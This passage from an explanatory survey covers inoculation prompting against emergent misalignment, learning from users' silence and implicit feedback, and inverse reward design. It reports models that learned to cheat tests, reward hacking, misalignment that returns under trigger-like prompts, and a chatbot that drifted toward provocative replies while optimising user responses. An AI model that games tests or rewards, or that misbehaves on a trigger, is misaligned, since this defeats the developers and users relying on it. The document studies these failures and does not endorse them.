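| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral instruction learned both traits. When the instruction accounted for one trait, the model learned the other. However, the results are sensitive to wording. Removing the request to be concise lowered the 75% figure to 35%.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on simple tasks and the odd tastes. The models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. The instruction's content matters, because a closely matched one with no mention of flaws in the code gave no protection.

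Wichers and colleagues tested a case that closely resembles CoinRun. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The model could succeed by judging the review or by checking for ambience. After ordinary training, it did badly on test reviews with the pattern reversed. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. In another test, every training example was a program that cheated by returning the one output its visible test required. With two of the four inoculation instructions tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

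The developer has to know about the unwanted trait to request it, a limit that Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. In CoinRun, someone would have had to notice that running right was a possible goal, and could then have moved some coins instead. Inoculation is more useful when the developer knows the proxy goal but better data are too expensive to collect.

### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues also offer a simple formula for the effect. Let *T* be how strongly a model shows some trait. Then

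change in *T* without the instruction = *k* × (*T* in the training answers − *T* the instruction already produces)

The factor *k* is the share of the learned change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for playfulness, and the untrained model scores 10 by default and 70 when told to be playful. Training without the instruction raises the default to 80. Training with the instruction adds only 10 points, from 70 to 80, so if *k* is 1 the default rises to 20. In a test covering eight traits, *k* was usually close to 1, and a little lower for large changes.

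The formula suggests choosing the instruction that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly in the untrained model. Across four settings, the correlation between this strength and the instruction's protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. There are exceptions. When the data taught a model to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions requesting harmful traits often fail to produce them, possibly because the untrained model refuses. Asking the model to play a villainous advisor brought these traits out more.

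The formula also explains how a wanted trait can get lost. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness from answers that had both. Telling the untrained model to be playful also made it more empathetic, so training had little empathy left to add, and the finished model learned neither trait. When they wanted playfulness without brevity, traits that aren't linked in this way, the model kept nearly all the playfulness.

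### Traits that come back

An inoculated model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only in certain contexts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction in front of every example. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the training instruction was restored.

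A user is unlikely to type that instruction, but Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts of a similar form, or prompts with the opposite meaning, can also bring the behaviour back. Training a model on answers it had written, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The problem matters outside the laboratory because Anthropic, they report, has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

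Similar wording is only a rough guide to which prompts are dangerous. Kwon and colleagues compared the network's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the closeness of these states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' wording. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. Comparing internal states could help developers decide which prompts to test, although a correlation doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour.

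In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trace part of the trouble to using one instruction on all the data. If the prompt in every example requests the unwanted trait, no example shows how to behave without that request. The wanted trait may also come to depend on the instruction. Their remedy, *stratified inoculation prompting*, needs a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait. In their main tests, these were 5% of the data. The researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training, each time under one of many prompts that did not request the unwanted trait. All the other examples kept the inoculation instruction.

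The experiments covered six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, such as answering in French and using capitals, or giving conditional guidance and giving dangerous medical advice. On average, models trained with the stratified method kept more of the wanted trait than those trained with plain inoculation and showed much less of the unwanted one. They also showed less emergent misalignment in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples just as often under the inoculation instruction helped less. These examples disambiguate the intended behavior, and they were more effective in the contexts where the model was supposed to behave differently.

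When flawed answers were mixed in with the clean examples, the unwanted trait appeared much more often, whereas clean answers left under the instruction did little harm. A developer should therefore put doubtful examples under the instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues built their datasets so that they knew which answers were clean, but a developer with real data would have to find out. The trained models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt requested it.

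### Does the model infer intent?

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model "perceives" malign intent in the training answers and shifts its general character to match, unless an instruction gives another explanation for the answers. Bayes' rule shows why that would be reasonable. Suppose an ordinary assistant leaves a security hole in 2% of its programs and a malicious one does so in 80%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 40. But if the user asked for an insecure program, and both assistants would supply one 80% of the time, the program is no evidence of malice.

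The educational requests fit this account, and so does the failure of the instruction that didn't mention flaws. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that an instruction can work through what the model has learned to associate with it. They taught a model that a character called Alice answers in German and one called Bob in Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice." Afterwards it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same instruction didn't prevent the model from answering in German as Bob.

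But a model could produce all these results without representing anyone's intent. Training changes a network to reduce its *loss*, which is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct next word. If an instruction makes the training answers more probable, the loss is lower and training changes the network less. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the trait less surprising.

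Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the loss and the gradient on a set of openly evil answers before Qwen2.5-7B had trained on any of them. Instructions to be evil reduced the average loss from 3.70 to 3.36, which makes a typical word about 1.4 times as probable. Neutral instructions did not reduce it. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to evil answers. The gradient pushed the activity further in that direction when there was no instruction, but this push fell nearly to zero when the model was instructed to be evil.

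These measurements support the account based on loss, but they don't complete it. When Grant and colleagues removed the push from training without an instruction, the model's evil score was almost unchanged, at 89.6 out of 100 instead of 90.0. When they removed it from inoculated training, the protection was unaffected. So the smaller push accompanies the protection but does not explain it. The model also doesn't simply learn to link the bad answers to whatever text precedes them, because models trained with neutral instructions or random sentences ended up about 95% as evil as models trained with none. Context does play some part, since changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the evil that remained after inoculation.

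The two accounts make different predictions when an instruction mentions a trait but doesn't explain it. Tan and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. A second copy, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Giving the second copy an instruction to *hate* owls during training prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. An account based on intent would predict the reverse, because loving birds explains an owl-lover's output better than hating owls does. Tan and colleagues think the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself.

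Other results also point to association. Models inoculated while training on insecure code give misaligned answers when prompted with "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe training examples, and found that prompts negating the instruction that contained the word often still produced misaligned behaviour. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a stated reason changes what a model learns from the same answers, but much weaker evidence that the model works out what its trainers intended. Grant and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is not yet fully explained.

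## What does silence tell the system?

In those experiments, every training example gave the model an answer to copy. A deployed system gets no response to most of what it does, including most of the cases where a response would clarify what the person wanted. What that silence shows, if anything, depends on what would have prompted the person to respond.

### A user who only objects

Suppose the email user sees a list of the assistant's deletions and never praises them. She objects to 30% of wrong deletions and, by mistake, to 2% of right ones. The assistant deletes an old unpaid invoice, as the one-month rule requires and the dealt-with rule forbids, and she says nothing. Her silence had probability 0.98 if the deletion was right and 0.70 if it was wrong, so it favours the one-month rule by 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 to 1. An objection would have favoured the dealt-with rule by 0.30/0.02 = 15 to 1,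 so it takes about eight silences to balance one objection.

Small ratios compound if the silences are independent. Ten silences on disputed messages multiply the odds by 1.4 to the power 10, or about 29, which is stronger evidence than the single approval in the earlier example. Since only 2% of messages are disputed, the assistant would have to handle about 500 messages to collect ten such silences.

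But perhaps she never opened the list. If there is an even chance of this, ten silences have probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.91 when the deletions were right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.51 when they were wrong. The ratio is now only about 1.8 to 1. Waiting longer does not help, because after ten silences the ratio slowly falls back towards 1. A user who was reading the list would eventually object even to a right deletion, so a very long silence is mostly evidence that she isn't reading it.

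Her silence regains its value as evidence if she shows that she was paying attention. Suppose she reads either the whole list or none of it, and she objects to a deletion on which the two rules agree. That objection doesn't favour either rule, but it shows that she saw the ten disputed deletions and didn't object to them, so her silence about them again counts as 29-to-1 evidence.

Other users sometimes thank the assistant but never complain. Suppose one of them thanks it after 30% of right deletions and 2% of wrong ones. She is then silent after 70% of right deletions and 98% of wrong ones, so her silence is 1.4 times as likely after a wrong deletion as after a right one. An assistant that doesn't know which kind of user it has can't tell whether silence makes a deletion more or less likely to have been right.

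### Learning the trainer's habits

Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore the rest, so a dog can take the lack of a treat as a sign that it did the wrong thing. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues) introduced two learning algorithms that use such habits. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account of both algorithms.

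The first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), uses three probabilities to model how a trainer responds. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ+ when she thinks an action is correct, and μ− when she thinks it is wrong. Together, these determine the probability of each response.

| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was wrong |
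|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

If ε is 0.05, a reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whatever the trainer's habits, because the factor 1 − μ+ cancels. The meaning of silence depends on those habits. A trainer with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 rewards nearly everything she likes and seldom punishes, so her silence has probability 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one, which makes it evidence for "wrong" by about 6 to 1. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is no evidence either way. The email user who only objects fits the same table, with μ+ = 1, μ− = 0.68 and ε = 1/16.

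SABL needs to know these numbers in advance. The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), works out μ+ and μ− during training. It starts by treating every pair of values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then alternates between two steps. Taking its current guess about the correct behaviour as true, it looks at how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and after wrong actions, which makes some habits more probable than others. It then uses those habits to score each action in each situation:

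score = ln((1 − ε)/ε) × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here β is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for silence, averaged over the probable habits. It is positive if silence suggests an action was correct and negative if it suggests the action was wrong. The algorithm picks the highest-scoring action in each situation and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

A learner can use explicit feedback in some situations to interpret silence in others. From the 98% of messages on which the two rules agree, the email assistant can learn how often the user objects to a correct deletion and, if it sometimes makes mistakes, how often she objects to a wrong one. If she never gives explicit feedback, I-SABL cannot determine which rule is right, because it starts with "silent when satisfied" and "silent when dissatisfied" as equally likely.

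Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms on volunteers, some recruited from dog-training forums. Each volunteer taught an animated dog to run towards rats that appeared at twelve positions around the screen, using rewards, punishments or neither. In the first study, SABL learned the right response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as points to maximise. This result provides little evidence about silence, however, because this version of SABL assumed that μ+ and μ− were equal and so ignored silence.

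The second study did test silence. I-SABL became fully correct in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. Both took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the positions right. I-SABL's advantage appeared only later, as one would expect if it first needed explicit feedback to learn the trainer's habits. Only 26 people finished training a virtual dog, and nearly all the participants had trained real dogs.

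That background affects when people give feedback. In 125 of the 227 volunteer sessions, the trainer usually responded to correct actions but not to wrong ones. In 93 the trainer usually responded to both, in six only to wrong actions, and in three to neither. Among paid online workers, whom the researchers had not sought out for their experience with dogs, the trainer usually responded to both in about 86% of sessions. Very few people in either group responded only to wrong actions. But they had all sat down to train something, whereas a user busy with her email might well speak up only when something has gone wrong.

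Loftin and colleagues also measured what happens when a learner is wrong about its trainer's habits. Simulated trainers taught an agent one of 192 possible behaviours in a grid, and the table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the right one.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, told the true habits | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, told the opposite habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
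| Mostly rewards | 69 | 65 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Systems that ignored silence learned slowly, but systems that took it to mean the opposite of what the person meant usually could not learn at all. Until a system has some information about a person's habits, it does better to treat silence as no evidence.

A trainer's habits can also change during training. In about 7% of sessions in the first study, the trainer began by mostly rewarding and later also punished mistakes. One participant described rewarding every correct move at first, then only some once the dog had improved. Early in that session, silence meant the dog had gone the wrong way, but later it often meant nothing. Both algorithms assume a trainer's habits stay fixed, so they would misread part of such a session.

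### Telling people what silence will mean

A developer might try to set people's habits instead of inferring them. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to watch videos of Pac-Man games and press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. They stayed silent about 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same games again, mirrored so they would look new.

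A learner that read silence as approval did better than one that read it as disapproval, even when the feedback came from people who had been told that silence would count as disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues consider it possible that people mean silence as approval whatever they are told. They also point out a simpler explanation, which is that the moves in the videos were much better than random. Marking every move as good, with no human feedback, worked better than marking every move as bad.

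In terms of Bayes' rule, the learner may have benefited from high prior odds that the moves were good, and the silences may have added nothing to those odds. If 99% of an email assistant's deletions are right, it could count each silence as approval and be right 99% of the time, even if the user had never opened the list, but it would have learned nothing new about the unpaid invoices.

The instructions did change how useful the feedback was. On one of the two boards, the learner averaged 354 points with no teacher and 413 with teachers told nothing about silence. With teachers told that silence would count as approval, it averaged 371, perhaps because they let more good moves pass without pressing a key. With teachers in the other group, it averaged 410, almost the same as with teachers told nothing.

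### Corrections only after a bad result

Silence is weak evidence in these examples largely because people overlook mistakes or don't bother to mention them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who corrects every mistake. An agent carries out a series of tasks for her. It knows the reward for each task, such as points for parking a car, but not her lasting preferences, such as courtesy towards other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse for her than the best one by more than a tolerance ε (not the error rate in SABL), it counts as a mistake and she demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise she says nothing.

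Suppose *d* numbers between −1 and 1 describe her lasting preferences. Each candidate goal is then a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The agent's algorithm surrounds all the candidates with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and acts as if the centre *c* were the intended goal. When it makes a mistake, let *x* be a list of how much of each feature its policy would have produced, and *x*\* the same list for her demonstration. Under the intended goal θ\*, the demonstration is better by more than ε. Under the goal at the centre, the agent's own policy was at least as good as hers. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes the task's own reward and leaves

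(θ\* − c) · (x\* − x) > ε

The intended goal must therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The algorithm discards the other side, fits the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and acts on the new centre from then on.

Each cut divides the ellipsoid's volume by at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). No cut removes a candidate within ε/2 of the intended goal on all *d* numbers, so the volume cannot shrink forever. Comparing the largest and smallest possible volumes shows that the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is of order d² log(d/ε). With ten preferences and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes, however many tasks there are.

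Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) mistakes if an opponent picks the tasks. The opponent sets tasks that each depend on a single preference, and adjusts the known reward so that the agent has an even chance of guessing wrong. The agent makes about d/2 mistakes in each pass through the preferences, and each pass halves every preference's range of possible values. The two bounds differ by roughly a factor of d, so a better algorithm might make far fewer mistakes than this one.

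An agent that chooses its own tasks needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every state's value to within ε, regardless of the number of states. Seven are enough for ε = 0.01. Like Amin and Singh's learner that designed its own environments, the agent halves the range of possible values for every state with each demonstration. Because it can also adjust the known reward, it can compare each state with a fixed reference state and needs no tournaments to find the best and worst states.

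The ellipsoid algorithm learns nothing when the person is silent, even though her silence in this setting proves that the agent's policy was within ε of the best. That rules out any goal under which the policy would have been further than ε from the best. But silence can never rule out the goal at the centre, because the agent's policy was the best available for that goal. A silence may therefore remove very few candidate goals, so the limit on mistakes depends only on the corrections.

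For the same reason, a long run without corrections doesn't show that the agent has found the intended goal. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, even though a great many candidate goals remain possible. Amin and colleagues prove that the centre is close to the intended goal once no possible task could lead to another mistake, but an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure that it reaches that point. The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them, so a rare case could cause the next one after ten thousand tasks without a correction.

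The result also depends on the person noticing every serious mistake. Amin and colleagues say that a poor policy she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems fair for a slightly slow route to work, but it is less convincing when the system deletes an unpaid invoice, which the email user may discover only when a reminder arrives with a late fee.

### What else the person could have done

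Silence is also a choice among options, in the sense Jeon and colleagues propose for other kinds of feedback. Someone watching a robot with an off switch can stop it or let it carry on. The off-switch game uses this choice to model whether a robot should let a person switch it off. If she does nothing, this suggests that she prefers what the robot is doing to a robot standing still, though she might prefer many other things to both. If the email user's only button shuts the assistant down, she may put up with a lost invoice because she wants the newsletters gone. If she had a button to restore single messages, her silence about the invoice would be better evidence for the one-month rule.

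When people do give feedback, the options they passed over are also evidence. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot heading for a goal near lava, with a person who could either push it onto another path or switch it off. In one layout, every available push would have sent the robot through lava, so the person usually switched it off. A robot that took the unused pushes into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person usually pushed the robot onto another path when she could have switched it off, so the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered. After feedback in either layout, this robot chose better paths in new surroundings than one that considered only the feedback it had received.

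Drawing an extra inference from the kind of feedback people choose is harmful if they choose it for an unrelated reason, such as which button is nearest. When a simulated person chose at random between pushing the robot and switching it off, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate formed a badly distorted posterior and chose worse paths. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping that assumption for people who seem to choose this way.

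### The state in which people left things

A system can also learn from what people did, or avoided doing, before it arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice sends a robot across a room with a vase in the middle, but forgets to tell it not to break the vase. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

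Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, calculates how probable the present state of the room would be under each candidate goal. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted until now that end in the state the robot sees. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one walk in five, and someone who did care never would. After ten walks, the probability of an intact vase is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 if Alice doesn't care and 1 if she does, so an intact vase is evidence that she cares, by a factor of about 9 to 1.

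In small simulated grids, a robot using the algorithm walked around the vase. It also picked apples without being told to, because two were already in the basket, and it used up a battery to keep a toy train running. Two methods that only penalised changes to the surroundings also avoided breaking the vase, but they did not pick the apples. These tests were deliberately easy in one respect, because the robot was given exact information about how its world worked and which features might matter.

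The robot broke a vase that stood far from Alice's route. Her walk would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the likelihood ratio was 1. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it spared the vase, because from some starting points her shortest route would have gone through it. This outcome was better, but the robot reached it by crediting Alice with avoiding a vase she may never have been near.

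The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, since one or two actions fit many goals. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but may underestimate what she wants, since two apples in a hundred steps suggest little interest in apples. Shah and colleagues add that some preferences leave no trace of this kind. People want oxygen in the air, for example, but nobody acted to put it there.

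The email user's inbox might contain evidence of her intent that her silence doesn't provide. If she has tidied it for years, deleting old paid invoices but keeping unpaid ones, she has already decided what to do with many messages on which the two rules disagree, and the one-month rule is very unlikely. If she has never deleted anything, the old unpaid invoices aren't evidence for either rule.

### Reading approval from the next message

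In conversation, people who give no rating often reveal their opinion in what they say next. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such signals alone. A person described several abstract shapes out of a set of ten, and the model had to select exactly those shapes within 20 turns. After each round of games, the researchers used an unmodified copy of the original model to judge from the person's later messages whether each selection was well received. They then retrained the playing model on the selections judged to be well received.

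Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. To test whether people had become better at describing shapes for the model, Chen and colleagues brought back the original version of the model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, so people's practice explains almost none of the gain. The judge made few serious errors. More than 90% of the selections it marked as approved had met with approval or a neutral response.

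The judge's instructions were to count simply moving on as approval. This interpretation of silence was fairly safe in the game because the person was paying attention, could see each selection, and could not win while a wrong shape remained selected. By contrast, a developer who accepts a piece of code and moves on may not have seen the bug. No message followed the final selection in each game, and Chen and colleagues left that selection out of the training data.

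Adding the disapproved selections to the training made the results worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from disapproval to avoid one selection, but not which of the many others was right. With only two candidate rules, as in the email example, disapproval of one is as informative as approval of the other, but few real tasks have only two candidates.

Such signals can mislead badly when a system optimises them. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from the public chatbot BlenderBot to train models that predicted how users would respond. For each turn the chatbot drafted 20 replies and sent the one with the best predicted response. The researchers tried several definitions of "best". For three of them, the table shows the share of messages that a language model judged controversial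 or unfriendly.

| How the chatbot chose its reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 17% | 9% |
| User likely to answer at all | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User likely to answer in 20 words or more | 17% | 12.5% |
| User likely to answer joyfully, in five words or more | 8.5% | 6% |

When replies were chosen because users would probably answer them, human judges liked them no better than the originals. Users answer provocations as well as good messages. Provocations may be rare enough in ordinary logs that an answer is weak evidence of a good message. But a chatbot that searches 20 drafts for the one most likely to get an answer will pick out the provocations, so an answer no longer indicates quality.

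The definition also treats a user's departure as a complaint about the last message. But *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* points out that satisfied users often leave too. The log entry is the same whether the user was satisfied or not.

Human judges preferred the replies chosen for joy, 36.5% to 27%, with the rest tied. Pang and colleagues warn that using this signal could have a drawback, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. They did not measure this effect. A user who wanted to talk about something painful would seldom have answered joyfully, however good the reply.

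## How should a system read an objective outside the situations it was written for?

The chatbot that picked replies users would probably answer went wrong because it applied a signal from ordinary conversations to drafts rarely found in them. A written objective can fail in the same way. Its author tests it in some situations and adjusts it until the results look right, and then the system uses it in others.

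In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a method of the same name that treats a written reward function as evidence about the intended one instead of as its definition. Suppose the email user tells her assistant to delete anything over a month old, after trying the rule on a folder of newsletters she has read. Taken literally, the rule deletes the unpaid invoice. But if the assistant treats the rule as evidence, it learns only that she liked what happened to the newsletters. A rule to delete only emails she has dealt with would have done the same to them, so the assistant still can't tell whether she wants the invoice deleted.

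Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech by considering what else the speaker could have said. But leaving something out is informative only if the speaker had a reason to mention it, and a user who tested her rule on newsletters had no reason to mention invoices.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, where the intended reward determines what counts as good:

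P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the average score that the intended reward assigns to the behaviour the written reward produces in the training environment. As in the Boltzmann model, β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over intended rewards to give the posterior.

Suppose a robot can reach its target in six steps over dirt, or in four steps if two of them are on grass. It loses a point for each step. The designer chooses between two reward functions, one for each route, and writes the one that keeps the robot on dirt. If she intends each grass cell to take off 2 extra points, the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8, so with β = 1 the probability that she writes this reward function is 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, the scores are −6 and −4, and the probability is 0.12. What she wrote is therefore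 evidence, by about 7 to 1, that she wants grass penalized.

Suppose the robot then moves to a map that also contains lava. Neither training route crossed any, so the intended weight on lava affects neither score. The designer was equally likely to write the same reward function whether she values a lava cell at −10, 0 or +10. The posterior on lava is therefore the same as the prior, provided the prior doesn't tie lava's weight to the weights of dirt and grass. Even if her reward function gives lava a weight of zero, that isn't evidence of the weight she intended, because she would never have seen the effect of a wrong one.

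### The rewards she could have written

The proportionality sign leaves out the hardest part of the calculation. To turn exp(β · V) into a probability, the robot has to divide it by the sum of the same expression over every reward function the designer could have written. The example had only two, but usually there are infinitely many, and the robot must work out how it would behave under each one. It can't skip the division, because the sum differs between intended rewards. Without it, an intended reward that added 100 points to every route would make anything the designer wrote look like an excellent choice, whereas dividing by the sum cancels those points.

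Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, the robot draws a sample of reward functions, plans a route for each in the training environment, and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate intended reward in the sample helped.

Alternatively, the robot can sum over the routes it could take instead of the rewards the designer could write, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot assumes she is better at designing rewards. Under this approximation, a written reward is only as informative as demonstrations in one environment, and it leaves the same kinds of ambiguity.

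### Planning for the worst case

A posterior that leaves the reward for lava uncertain is useful only if the robot plans with it sensibly. Suppose the robot draws three reward functions from its posterior, with lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and finds a shortcut over two lava cells that saves 4 points.

| Weight on lava | Value of the shortcut compared with the detour |
|---|---|
| −10 | −16 |
| 0 | +4 |
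| +10 | +24 |

The average is +4, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Averaging discards the uncertainty, since the robot would also take the shortcut if it were sure that lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −16 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour, so the robot stays off the lava.

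The robot can look for the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new. One sampled reward function values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and another has the values reversed. Over the whole route, each sample gives a total of 0. If the robot takes the worst value for each cell separately, the total is −20. In preliminary tests, the step-by-step method was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot works from a limited sample of reward functions, which may not include one that gives every terrain a low value.

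An option's worst case also depends on which option the robot compares it with. The table gives the shortcut's scores relative to the detour. If the robot instead scored the detour relative to the shortcut, the detour's scores would be +16, −4 and −24. Its worst case would be −24, against 0 for the shortcut, so the same cautious robot would walk over the lava. A cautious robot therefore needs a default that it departs from only with good reason.

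One possible default is the robot's starting position, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Another is the behaviour that the written reward produced in training, and a third is to score each route against the others available. The training behaviour worked best in the preliminary tests, probably because the new maps usually still offered a route much like one from training. The best default may differ in other situations.

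### The Lavaland experiments

The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often the robot entered lava when it used their method and when it took the written reward literally.

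The test for *side effects*, harm the designer forgot to penalise, matched the lava example. The robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, and the researchers picked the written reward at random. The robot that took this reward literally sometimes walked through lava that lay on its route, while the robot using inverse reward design treated the weight on lava as unreliable.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. In the test for it, the robot had two sensors, which each reported whether a cell was grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps the first reported lava as grass and the second reported it as the target. The literal robot went to the lava when its reward function relied on the second sensor. A reward function that relied on the first would have fitted the training maps equally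 well, so the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified correctly. In both tests, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal robot.

These robots were given features that distinguished the new terrain. In two harder tests, they received only noisy readings of 50 numbers per cell, and lava produced a different pattern from the other terrains. In one version, the designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 readings from grass, dirt and the target, without considering lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because formulas that penalised lava's unfamiliar readings would have fitted the training data just as well.

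In the other version, the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and wrote the reward in terms of those labels. All the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A finished reward function mainly shows what the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who is designing a flight-booking assistant. She prefers cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function considers only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. When she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she is done. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant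 later books one.

Ordinary inverse reward design would rightly leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights. To find out more, Mindermann and colleagues have the assistant ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that ignore stops. Optimizing one would select the $6 overnight flight, and optimizing the other would select an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't book either, but she prefers the $8 flight. If the flights are otherwise alike, she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

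Comparisons among inferior options can therefore reveal preferences that the best option does not. Picking the best of five candidate reward functions has five possible outcomes, while ranking all five has 120. The assistant chooses each question for its expected information gain. It can also fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set one or two, perhaps by moving a slider and watching the assistant's behaviour change.

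Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight bookings and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. In most tests, the learner had a million candidate reward functions and asked 20 questions about one training environment. It then planned in 100 new environments using the average of its posterior.

In a smaller test with 10,000 candidates, a designer's first answer gave more information when the designer chose from all the candidates than from a few. But after as few as five questions, small sets gave better results in the new environments, even when the researchers picked the sets at random. Choosing the sets for information gain did better still.

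The true reward could also be more complicated than the ones Alice chose between. From her choices between simple weighted sums, the learner could infer a reward function with hundreds of interactions between features. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a simple weighted sum, it performed badly despite becoming confident.

Every test used a simulated designer whose choices followed the same formula, with the same β, that the learner assumed. The tests therefore show how well the questions work when the learner's model of the designer is exactly right.

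Nor can these questions resolve doubt about lava if the training map has none.

### Updating when something new appears

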